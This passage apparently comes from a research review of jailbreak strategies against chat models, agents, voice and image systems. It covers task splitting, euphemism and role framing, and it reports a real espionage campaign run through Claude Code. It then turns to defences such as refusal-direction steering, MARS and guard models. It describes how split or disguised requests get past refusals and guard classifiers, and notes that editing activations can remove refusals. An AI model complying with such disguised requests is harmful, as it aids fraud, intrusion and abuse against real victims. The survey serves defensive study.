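The experiment compared splitting with PAIR, an automated jailbreak that tries to get the forbidden answer directly. On the biology questions, with Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on average and PAIR leaked 0.43. With Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, the averages were 0.59 and 0.28. Splitting also leaked more on the chemistry questions, but with Mistral-7B the difference could easily be due to chance. In every comparison, a guard model flagged the split questions less often than PAIR's prompts. With Mistral-7B on the biology questions, it raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack for splitting and 1.15 for PAIR.

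With more recent chat models, too, attackers gained more from hiding their purpose than from trying to overcome a refusal. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave more useful help when a fraud or cybercrime task was split into harmless-sounding pieces than when the request was openly malicious. The usability score for Claude Sonnet 4's help rose from 1.25 to 2.03. Jailbreaks placed in the system prompt made no clear difference.

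### Splitting tasks for an agent

With an agent, the attacker can skip much of the work that these chat attacks require, because the parts can combine in the files and databases that the agent changes.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a benchmark to measure this. It has 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with financial records, in a simulated workplace with real software. An agent receives each task either whole or in parts. GPT-4o split the tasks, usually into about six parts, and three guard models classified about 97% of the parts as harmless. An attack counted as a full success only if it passed every check for its task. Most checks inspected the final state of the software, and GPT-4o judged the rest. The table shows the percentages of refusals and full successes.

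| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Full success, whole task | Full success, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

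Apart from Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused few tasks to begin with, the agents refused 88.3–96.4% of whole tasks but only 5.5–16.6% of split ones. Their full success rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Refusals fell even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined any part of it, which gave the agent several chances to refuse. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have since replaced several of those tested.

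The two strongest models had lower success rates than the smaller ones from the same companies. They refused more often, but that explains only part of the difference. Among the tasks it did not refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 58% and GPT-5-mini on 72%. After reading some of the runs, the researchers attribute the rest of the difference to overthinking. Across all seven agents, mistakes in execution caused at least two thirds of the failures on split tasks. A more reliable agent could therefore be easier to misuse in this way, unless it also became better at noticing the task's overall purpose.

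Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation history after each part to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. The agent could learn about earlier parts only from what it had left in the software. This is realistic for a careful attacker, but no single conversation contained the whole task, so the low refusal rates do not show that an agent would miss the task's purpose if it could see all the parts together.

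Three of the agents were also tested on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark that spreads a task over several turns. Splitting the tasks lowered GPT-5-mini's refusal rate from 46.0% to 24.4%, a much smaller drop than in DecompBench. Seeing the earlier turns may have helped the agent refuse, but the tasks and the method of splitting also differ. Running the DecompBench parts with and without the history would separate these explanations.

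### What the weak model rules out

An attacker would have no reason to split a task if a weak model without safety training could do the whole thing. To test whether one could, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to stop it refusing. It refused none of the 253 tasks, but it fully completed none and passed only 5.9% of the individual checks, so the tasks evidently require more ability than that model has.

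The control doesn't show that an attacker needs a stronger model for the parts, because the weak model never tried them. It also doesn't show how much of the rise in success came from avoiding refusals, because splitting the task also provides a plan and makes each step easier, which would help even an agent that never refused.

Results for Qwen3-Coder-30B give a rough idea of this second effect. It refused about 24% of the whole tasks and fully completed about 21% of the rest. With the tasks split into steps, it completed about 33% of those it did not refuse. The two groups contain different tasks, so the comparison is imperfect, but some of the improvement probably came from the easier steps. Avoiding refusals must have mattered much more for the agents that refused around nine in ten whole tasks.

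Decomposition therefore works both in chat and on agents, and DecompBench shows that splitting a task gets past refusals that hold when the task is given whole. This is good evidence of recurrence but not yet of content transfer, because none of these studies gave one model the same split task both as chat questions and as an agent task.

### Euphemism on agents

None of these experiments tested euphemism alone on agents. The splitting step in DecompBench also removed alarming vocabulary, so its results combine the effects of dividing the task and softening its wording. A third condition, with the whole task in milder language, would show how much the wording contributed.

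The closest evidence comes from agents that operate a phone. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports that most of the commercial agents it tested reacted mainly to openly malicious tasks, such as threats, and rarely to tasks whose harm was hidden behind an ordinary-looking action. Several open models, including UI-TARS-1.5-7B, refused no tasks in either group. But the two groups involved different requests, so the wording may not explain the difference in reactions.

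Euphemism may also face an obstacle with agents that it does not face in chat. A chatbot can write about "the brown birthday thing" without ever using the word "cake". An agent that places an order has to work out what the phrase means and select a real product, so its tool call may name the chocolate cake. The model, or a check on the call, would then have another chance to recognise the request. However, the low refusal rates in the tool experiments suggest that models often miss such chances even when the request is stated plainly.

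## Reports from deployed systems

DecompBench simulates an attacker who gives an agent a forbidden task in harmless-looking parts, much as a real attacker had already done. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a hacking group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

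### Two strategies in one campaign

The attackers used decomposition and role framing. They built a framework that divided each operation into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". They also claimed to work for genuine cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test a client's defences. People did an estimated 10–20% of the work, mostly choosing targets and approving the main steps, and Claude did the rest.

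The two strategies, splitting the attack into separate tasks and presenting it as authorised testing, probably depended on each other. Later in the campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, a task that does not look harmless even by itself. The story about authorised testing could have made such tasks seem acceptable, and it would have been more believable to an instance that saw only one task. Anthropic does not separate the two effects. It also published no prompts, so outsiders cannot check its judgement that each task looked legitimate.

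It is also unclear how much information each Claude instance had about the campaign. Anthropic writes that Claude carried out the parts without access to the wider malicious context, but also that the framework used Claude to divide up the work and that Claude kept track of operations over several days. Some instances may therefore have had information about much of the campaign. If so, the attack must have relied more on role framing than a pure decomposition attack would.

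Unlike an experiment, this case had no control in which the attackers asked for the whole operation openly. Nobody knows how Claude would have responded, although the agents in DecompBench refused around nine in ten whole tasks. The figures for targets and intrusions do not give an attack success rate, because an intrusion could fail after Claude had complied with every request. The target's defences might have held, for example. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers may therefore have overcome Claude's refusals far more often than they broke into a target.

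The case does show that both strategies worked on a commercial agent when an attacker with a serious purpose used it against real organisations. This is particularly useful evidence for role framing, which the surveys barely describe on agents and the experiments with tool calls did not isolate. The report gives no results for the newer models that have since replaced the Claude models of 2025.

### Which cases become public

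The public learns of a case of misuse only if the attack works, someone notices it and the company publishes it. Suppose 1,000 people try role framing on the canteen's assistant, another 1,000 try decomposition, and each strategy succeeds 100 times. The staff notice 20 of the role-framing successes, because a request to play a grandmother reciting recipes stands out in the logs, but only 2 of the decomposition successes, because questions about ovens look ordinary. If the canteen published every case it noticed, role framing would seem ten times as common as decomposition, and the 1,800 failed attempts would not appear.

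At the peak of the espionage campaign, the attackers' framework made thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually led to the campaign's detection. A slower attacker might have escaped detection for longer, so published cases probably overrepresent attacks that generate heavy traffic.

A company also sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic acknowledges this, but adds that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". DecompBench makes this claim plausible, since task splitting worked on agents from several companies, but the espionage report contains no evidence about other models. If an attacker divided a task between two companies' models, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, each company would see only part of it.

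More cases have followed. Anthropic gives the groups it investigates code names, such as GTG-1002 for the one behind the espionage campaign, and the malware research index Malpedia lists 37 such names under a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. A longer list could be due to more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish, and the names don't indicate which strategies the groups used.

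### A developer's comparison of text and speech

Developers who test their own systems can avoid some of these problems because they can count failures as well as successes. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains the clearest comparison between modalities. OpenAI converted the prompts from its existing text safety tests to synthetic speech, then used its text classifier to judge a transcript of each spoken answer. The card gives the results as shares of requests, with one set in the main text and another in an appendix.

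| Result | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided unsafe output, main text | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Did not wrongly refuse, main text | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Avoided unsafe output, appendix | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Did not wrongly refuse, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI concluded that its safety training for text had carried over to speech. The small gaps support this for the requests it tested, though the card does not explain why the two sets differ or give the number of prompts in each. It also reports only averages, so readers cannot tell whether the same requests drew unsafe answers in both speech and text.

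OpenAI's transcript filter may also partly explain the result, since it is unclear from the card whether the filter was active during the tests.

The tests left out much of what makes speech different from text. OpenAI avoided or rewrote prompts that rely on symbols or layout, because a synthetic voice reads them badly. This excludes attacks such as ReNeLLM, though it is sensible for ordinary users, who seldom speak in code. In a separate test with 30 synthetic voices, changing the speaker made no overall difference to safety. However, OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that the model became less safe with poor recordings, background noise or echoes, and when someone interrupted its answer.

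The comparison also provides little evidence about jailbreaks, because the card gives no separate results for them. The GPT-4o audio model that Peng and colleagues later tested refused nearly all plain requests in both text and speech, but a fictional framing worked far more often in speech than in text. A developer who tested only plain requests could correctly find that refusals carry over from text to speech and still miss a large weakness to fictional framing.

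OpenAI set stricter rules for erotic and violent content in speech than in text because it thought that hearing such material could be more harmful than reading it. A model that follows both sets of rules perfectly should therefore sometimes refuse to say something that it would write.

### What newer cards disclose

OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-Live-1 reports more realistic speech tests but doesn't compare speech with text. Besides the synthetic prompts described earlier, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations. The table gives the safety scores (1 is the best possible) for the six categories that appear in both tests.

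| Category | Real prompts, older model | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

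Averaged over these categories, the new model scored 22 percentage points higher than the old one on synthetic prompts but only 4 points higher on real ones. The old model had less room to improve on the real prompts, which explains some of the difference. OpenAI also notes that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and that users sometimes keep pushing for unsafe answers.

OpenAI chose the real prompts around cases that the older voice models had handled badly, which favours the new model in the comparison. People who plan to misuse a system also have little reason to share their recordings, so the sample probably includes few of them. According to the card, OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating the response, so it is unclear whether the model received the original recording or only the transcript. If it received only the transcript, the test could not detect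 a weakness to tone or noise.

A deployed product may also contain models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* explains that developers can have the voice model pass reasoning and tool calls to a text model, including one from another company. The card's results apply to GPT-Live-1 paired with OpenAI's own models, so they may not hold when the text model comes from another company.

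OpenAI's 2025 tests of image generation used the same two measures as its comparison of text and speech, but different prompts. OpenAI built these prompts from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the image safeguards. The scores therefore can't be compared with the GPT-4o scores for text.

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 breaks its results down by subject. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it covers, showed a forbidden picture for 0.52% of sexual prompts and 2.86% of prompts about wrongdoing. The published percentages fit sets of 193 and 245 prompts. If those were the sizes, the model showed one forbidden picture in the first set and seven in the second, and the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI does not break the results down by attack strategy. It puts jailbreak attempts in an "other" category with religious figures,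 fabricated pictures of real people and several other subjects, so readers can't learn how well the system resists euphemism or any other strategy.

In the same card's one comparison with text, OpenAI says that its monitor for dangerous biological content in images catches about as much, and raises about as few false alarms, as its similar systems for text. OpenAI gives no figures, and the claim is about a filter rather than the image model's own refusals.

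Google publishes results for text and image input side by side, but only as changes from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists changes of +0.10% for text and −0.33% for image input compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* lists changes of −3.1% for text and −2.3% for image input compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the starting levels, these figures can't show whether refusals carry over between text and images. A model that failed on 1% of text requests and 20% of image requests could show the same changes as one that failed on 1% of both.

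For speech, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists the company's safety policies and the kinds of test it ran. It gives scores for conversation, audio reasoning and tool use, but none for safety. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists newer models for text, speech and images.

Neither OpenAI's voice and image cards nor Google's card for Flash Live includes a test of whether a model that refuses a request in conversation also refuses to carry it out with tools. The companies are well placed to run such comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, video and audio, so its developers could present the same forbidden requests in all four forms and publish the result for each request. Outsiders could then see which requests succeed in more than one form, as well as the average success rates.

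### Misuse of image generators

Misuse of image generators is harder to document. A forbidden picture may circulate widely, but the prompt that produced it usually stays with the user and the company. Without the prompt, an investigator can't tell whether the user relied on a euphemism, described a lookalike or simply asked for the picture. Even with the prompt, the investigator would still need to test whether the system would have refused a plain request.

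OpenAI has at least some of this information. According to its Images 2.5 card, it studied how harm occurs in actual use and changed its tests to focus more on harmful results. That should help with lookalikes such as the clay cake, because tests of results check the picture as well as the subject named in the prompt. But the card doesn't describe individual cases or the wording people used.

The security company Mindgard reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) that its researchers got ChatGPT to produce sexualised pictures of fictitious and real people. The test was more realistic than an experiment on an old open model because it used a deployed product, but it does not show that ordinary users had found the same weakness.

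The laboratory evidence for euphemism and visual similarity is therefore much stronger than the evidence from real misuse. Some people who misuse image generators may not need either strategy, because the generators that Zhu and colleagues tested refused very few openly harmful requests.

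## Defences inside the model

Developers have much more safety data for text than for any other form. Unsafe pictures and videos are harder to collect, so models that accept images tend to rely on refusals their underlying text model learned. A defence that works on the model's internal activations might make those refusals more effective. If a harmful request produces similar activations whatever form it takes, as assumed in the bound on spoken attacks, a safety signal taken from text could also protect against harmful requests in pictures, speech and tool calls.

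### The refusal direction

To find such a signal, researchers collect requests that a model refuses and requests that it accepts. They record the activations in one layer at the end of each prompt and subtract one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

The result $\hat{d}$, which has length 1, is the model's *refusal direction* in that layer. Suppose a layer of the canteen's assistant held only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) for requests about chocolate cake and (1, 1) for requests about soup. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{d}$ is (0.6, 0.8). Adding $5\hat{d}$ to the layer's numbers for a typical soup request moves them from (1, 1) to (4, 5), the average for cake requests, and the assistant will probably refuse to discuss soup.

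*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to chat models' activations made them refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the same two-way control, in which the sign of the added vector determines whether the model leans towards refusing or complying. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can therefore weaken its refusals as well as strengthen them, so this kind of defence only makes sense where the defender controls the running model.

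A single direction can be useful for controlling refusal, but later work suggests that it does not fully describe refusal, even in text. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this argument in its title. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions used together on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B did not capture everything that refusal involves outside safety.

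### Why uncorrected steering refuses everything

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took refusal directions from text and used them on images and videos. They first tried the simplest approach, which strengthens whatever part of the activation $h$ already lies along the refusal direction:

$$h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, which pushes each input further in the direction it already leans, towards refusal or acceptance. The researchers asked three models to describe safe and unsafe pictures. In most layers, steering made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried some information about pictures. But steering at one layer of Gemma 3 also made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures.

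The cause was that all pictures, safe or not, produced activations with a shared component that pointed strongly along the refusal direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being a picture contributes 5 along that direction, safe content contributes −1 and unsafe content contributes +1. The total is 4 for a safe picture and 6 for an unsafe one. Both are positive, so steering pushes both pictures towards refusal.

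D'Incà and colleagues call their corrected method MARS. It estimates the shared component from pictures of random colours, which have no content to be safe or unsafe, and subtracts their average activation $\mu_{\text{neutral}}$. In the example, this removes the 5 and leaves −1 and +1. MARS then steers an input only if the remainder still points towards refusal:

$$(h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot \hat{d} > 0$$

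The size of the push is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. This is meant to keep the result within the range that the text data covered. The push does not depend on how far an input passes the test, so a safe picture that is barely on the wrong side still gets a full push. MARS chooses the layer using text and the coloured pictures, and steers only the first token of the answer. It needs no unsafe pictures at any stage.

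Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures without the correction and 7.3% with it. Eight coloured pictures worked nearly as well as 128.

### What MARS gained and what it cost

The table shows refusal rates in per cent. Before steering, none of the models refused more than 0.5% of safe pictures. The video test pairs an unsafe video with a harmless-sounding typed request, and D'Incà and colleagues did not run it on Gemma 3. Newer Gemma and Qwen models have since appeared.

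| Model | Unsafe pictures, before | Unsafe pictures, MARS | Safe pictures, MARS | Unsafe videos, before | Unsafe videos, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 28.8 | 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 4.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 2.2 | 28.8 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.6 | 26.2 | 78.2 |

The largest gain in refusal rate on video was 59.4 percentage points, on Qwen3-VL, although neither the refusal direction nor the correction used any video. InternVL 3.5 gained only 7 points. A rival defence trained on unsafe pictures raised InternVL's refusal rate to 76.9%, so the model could be made to refuse these videos, but the text direction had little effect. On Qwen3-VL, the text direction did better than the trained defence, which reached only 40.3%.

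A rise in refusals can overstate the gain in safety. The picture test asks for a description, and describing a violent photograph may be harmless or even useful. Another test, which paired harmful pictures with neutral requests, measured both refusals and safe answers. On Qwen3-VL, MARS raised refusals from 62.0% to 98.3%, but safe answers rose only from 92.0% to 99.6%, because most of the answers that were not refusals had already been safe. On InternVL 3.5, MARS brought refusals to 88.3% and safe answers to 79.8%, so the guard model judged at least 8.5% of the answers unsafe even though they contained a refusal phrase. For video, the researchers report only refusals of unsafe videos, so the 59.4-point rise doesn't show how much harm MARS prevented or how many harmless videos it would block.

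With the method applied, Qwen3.5 refused almost none of the safe pictures, but its accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models lost no accuracy. A developer would have to check each model on ordinary tasks before using the method.

### How much do the directions overlap?

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several older defences that subtract a direction from the activations. It tested them on five open models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B, at three layers each. All five models are older than those in the MARS study, and the audit did not include MARS.

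One of the directions came from text prompts that the models refused or answered. Another was the average change in activations when a harmless picture accompanied the same prompt. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.35 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.65, far more than chance would produce. But the share of the picture's effect that lies along the text direction is the square of the cosine, which is only about 12% for a cosine of 0.35.

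This figure is the similarity between the text refusal direction and Yin and colleagues' picture direction, which describes what happens when any picture is present. The picture direction is not a refusal direction for pictures. It is closer to the shared component that MARS removes, so the two studies are compatible. The presence of a picture partly overlaps with the text refusal signal, and a defence that ignores this overlap can confuse the two.

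Subtracting the picture's effect restored refusals. The researchers tested this on a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using prompts that the model refused without a picture. With an attack picture, the model refused 15.9% of them. Subtracting the picture's effect raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Across all 15 combinations of model and layer, subtracting the picture's effect raised the refusal rate by an average of 22 points, compared with 17 using the text direction. Telling the model in writing to ignore the picture raised it by 27 points, but that doesn't help someone who wants an answer about the picture.

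These gains also depend heavily on how refusals are identified. They were measured by matching refusal phrases at the start of the answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, it counted 81–95% as refusals before any defence, and the average gain from subtracting the picture's effect fell from 41 points to 8 in the same set of tests. The smaller effect was still specific to that direction.

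No defence was best on every model, and directions did not transfer between models. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations of the same length, so the researchers could swap their picture directions. The directions were almost unrelated, with cosines below 0.04, and neither restored refusals on the other model. A defender can reuse the method but has to measure the directions again for each model.

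### Corrections for each modality

Other methods borrowed from text also seem to need correction. *SGM* (2025) fitted an intervention on individual neurons to text, then applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B. It cut 161 of 313 answers to fewer than 50 tokens. A version calibrated on both pictures and text did so for only 3.

*SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of a model's input with those of a written safety instruction. In a few early layers, the method removes the parts of the input that differ most from the instruction, then restores harmless information in later layers. It has to process images and text separately because their activations start at different distances from the instruction's. The researchers tested it on three models that are now old.

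For speech, *SARSteer* (2025) leaves the recording as it is and adds a written refusal to the input. It uses the resulting change in the model's activations as the steering direction. It then removes the part of that direction that overlaps with harmless speech, so that the model doesn't start refusing ordinary questions.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, give a reason to expect text directions to work on speech. In each of five models, they removed a refusal direction at various points in the component that processes sound and in the text model behind it, then measured how far the model's first word in reply to spoken requests shifted from refusing towards complying. The large effects were all in the text model. On Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction fitted to typed prompts had 99% of the effect on speech of one fitted to speech, even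 though the cosine between them was only 0.76. A direction fitted to speech had 73% of the effect on typed prompts of one fitted to typed prompts.

All the recordings were synthetic voices reading written prompts word for word, so the model may have relied on something like an internal transcript. The effect was still three quarters as large when the researchers paraphrased the requests, so shared wording can't be the full explanation. The first word is also an imperfect guide to the rest of the answer, since similar shifts turned most refusals into harmful answers on one model and none on another.

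In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) report a similar result for images and audio. Changing a refusal direction had an effect in the text part of the models, but not in the image or audio encoders or the parts that connect them to the text model. The effect depended on harmful text in the prompt, not on the content of the image or recording. They tested only one family of methods, so the encoders may contain a different kind of signal. The result also leaves open how well a text direction would handle a request whose harm is entirely in the image.

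### Tool calls

When a model uses tools, the input is still text and only the form of the output changes. Gupta, Saha and colleagues used matched prompts to show that models often make unsafe tool calls after refusing the matching request in chat. They also measured the refusal signal in the same five open models, by taking the refusal direction from chat prompts and checking how strongly each tool prompt activated it. On average, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat in every model except Llama-3.1-70B.

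A weak signal predicted unsafe calls fairly well, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.86. The AUC is the chance that the signal is weaker for a randomly chosen prompt that led to an unsafe call than for a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

The researchers then restored the signal to its level in the matching chat prompt. This should have eliminated the unsafe calls if the weak signal were their only cause. The table gives the results in per cent, except for the AUC.

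| Model | AUC | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented because the model made no call | Unsafe share of the calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.81 | 24 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 20 | 13 | 93 |
| Command R 7B | 0.77 | 34 | 29 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 90 | 87 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 13 | 9 | 96 |

Restoring the signal prevented 13–90% of unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. When a model still made a call, it was usually unsafe. Gemma's 90% is based on only about 39 unsafe calls. Llama has the best AUC but the smallest improvement, so a signal that predicts a behaviour does not necessarily control it.

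On Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of calls for harmless requests. A gentler push on Mistral reduced unsafe calls modestly, from 27% to 17% of harmful requests, and left harmless tool use unchanged. A safety reminder in the system prompt sometimes did more. Among requests Gemma had refused in chat, it made unsafe calls for 25% with a neutral prompt and 3% with the reminder. On Qwen, the rate with the reminder was still 39%.

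These may not have been good refusal directions. On Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction made the models refuse more harmful chat requests, the opposite of what should happen. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves harmless answers nearly unchanged. The directions fitted to chat and to tool prompts also differed considerably on Command R (cosine 0.39) and Llama (0.21), compared with 0.74–0.80 for the other models. A better-chosen signal might control tool calls more precisely. For now, the results support using the signal as an alarm, perhaps to trigger a closer check of the call, but not as a safeguard by itself.

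### Safety training on text alone

Steering changes a model while it runs. Developers can also train a model to change its weights, and early results suggested that text alone was enough for this training. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) tested *unlearning*, a form of training that makes harmful answers less likely, on models that accept pictures. Unlearning with both pictures and text worked no better than unlearning with text alone, and took much more work. The paper's explanation was that all information in these models passes through the language model.

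Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning on text protects against harmful pictures, and the reverse. They used LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which much newer models have since replaced. After unlearning on text, harmful pictures succeeded as little as 0.4% of the time. After unlearning on pictures, harmful text still succeeded 13.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Text therefore seems the better modality to train on, but the researchers still recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviour by showing the forbidden request as written words in a picture. They conclude that the unlearning mostly changed when the models refused and left the harmful knowledge in place.

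The remedy concentrates the training on the parts of the model that matter most for carrying its effects from one modality to the other. This cut the 13.9% to 1.4% and brought the success of attacks using words written in pictures close to zero. The unlearning still uses one modality, but choosing which parts to train requires a small set of examples from the other.

*One Anchor for All* (2026) takes a similar approach. It identifies neurons involved in safety across several languages and across text and pictures, then trains only those neurons on English text. Safety improved in languages not included in the training and on jailbreak tests with pictures. Both studies suggest that the effects of text training extend further when developers first identify the parts of the model that the modalities share.

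The same training material can affect safety in opposite ways depending on the model and on whether the material is text or audio, though the evidence here does not come from safety training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) trained models further on harmless questions, either as recordings or as transcripts of the same recordings. In one comparison on Audio Flamingo 3, the jailbreak success rate fell from 7.7% to 2.1% after training on the transcripts and rose to 20.2% after training on the recordings. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the transcripts usually weakened safety more than the recordings did. The paper attributes the difference to how closely each model's design aligns sound with text.

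Refusal training in text fails most clearly when the output is a picture. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a controlled test of euphemism on models that both write and draw. The researchers trained the models in text to refuse requests about feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The models then refused to draw feet when the prompt used the ordinary word, but refused only 24% of the time when it used a rare expression for the same thing. The training had attached the refusal to a word and left the models' ability to draw feet intact.

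### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use attacks designed without the defence in mind. A real attacker may know about the defence and look for inputs that avoid it. D'Incà and colleagues did not test MARS against such an attacker. Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and point out that someone who knew the direction could make a picture whose effect is mostly in other directions.

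Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) did run an adaptive test in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. Their defence, JRS-Rem, is based on the observation that models often recognise a harmful request but answer it anyway when a picture is attached. Many of the harmful answers contain safety warnings. The researchers averaged the activations for attacks that worked and for attacks that the model refused, and took the difference as a "jailbreak direction". If a picture moves the activations too far in this direction, JRS-Rem removes that part of the movement. Unlike MARS, it needs examples of successful attacks with pictures, so it doesn't show that a defence can be built from text alone.

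On one set of harmful requests with pictures, JRS-Rem reduced the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 84.9% to 12.4%. On the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate was already low and fell from 2.4% to 0.9%.

In the adaptive test, the attacker had full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B and the defence, and optimised part of a picture against both. On 100 requests, an attack made without knowledge of the defence succeeded 79% of the time on the undefended model and 12% on the defended one. Three versions that took the defence into account succeeded 14%, 6% and 12% of the time.

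That is encouraging, but it is one type of attack on one old model. The search also seems to have been weak. It got only 6%, although an attacker who knows about the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, which got 12%. A thorough search should get at least 12%, and might get considerably more. JRS-Rem also does nothing against a jailbreak written entirely in text, because it corrects only the change that a picture causes.

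## Defences around the model

Steering a model's activations requires access to its internals, which most companies that build on a commercial model don't have. They can still check the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions, and each user's requests over time. The table shows which modalities each check has to handle and which strategies it could catch.

| What the check inspects | What it has to handle | Euphemism and role framing | Visual similarity | Decomposition |
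|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Every input modality | If it recognises the disguised meaning | If it can predict the picture | Rarely, since each part looks harmless |
| The finished output | Every output modality | If the forbidden content appears openly | If it examines the picture itself | If one output contains the whole |
| A proposed action | Tool calls | If the action itself breaks a rule | Rarely relevant | If a single step breaks a rule |
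| A user's history | Every input modality | If repeated attempts give the user away | If repeated attempts give the user away | If one account sends enough of the parts |

The entries are inferred from the information available to each check rather than from test results, because studies of defences rarely sort their attacks by these strategies.

### One guard for four modalities

In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind FVH-Bench) trained one guard model, OmniGuard, for text, images, video and audio, instead of a separate one for each. They started from the omni-model Qwen2.5-Omni and used more than 210,000 examples, each with a safety label, the type of any violation and an explanation written by another model. OmniGuard produces the same three things for new material.

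They tested it on 15 benchmarks, 12 with a single modality and three that combine two. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that are really unsafe, with recall $R$, the share of unsafe items that the guard flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

To test whether guard training carries over to a new modality, the researchers also trained versions that each left one out. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent. The first two score columns come from the main tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the last two come from the experiment with omitted modalities.

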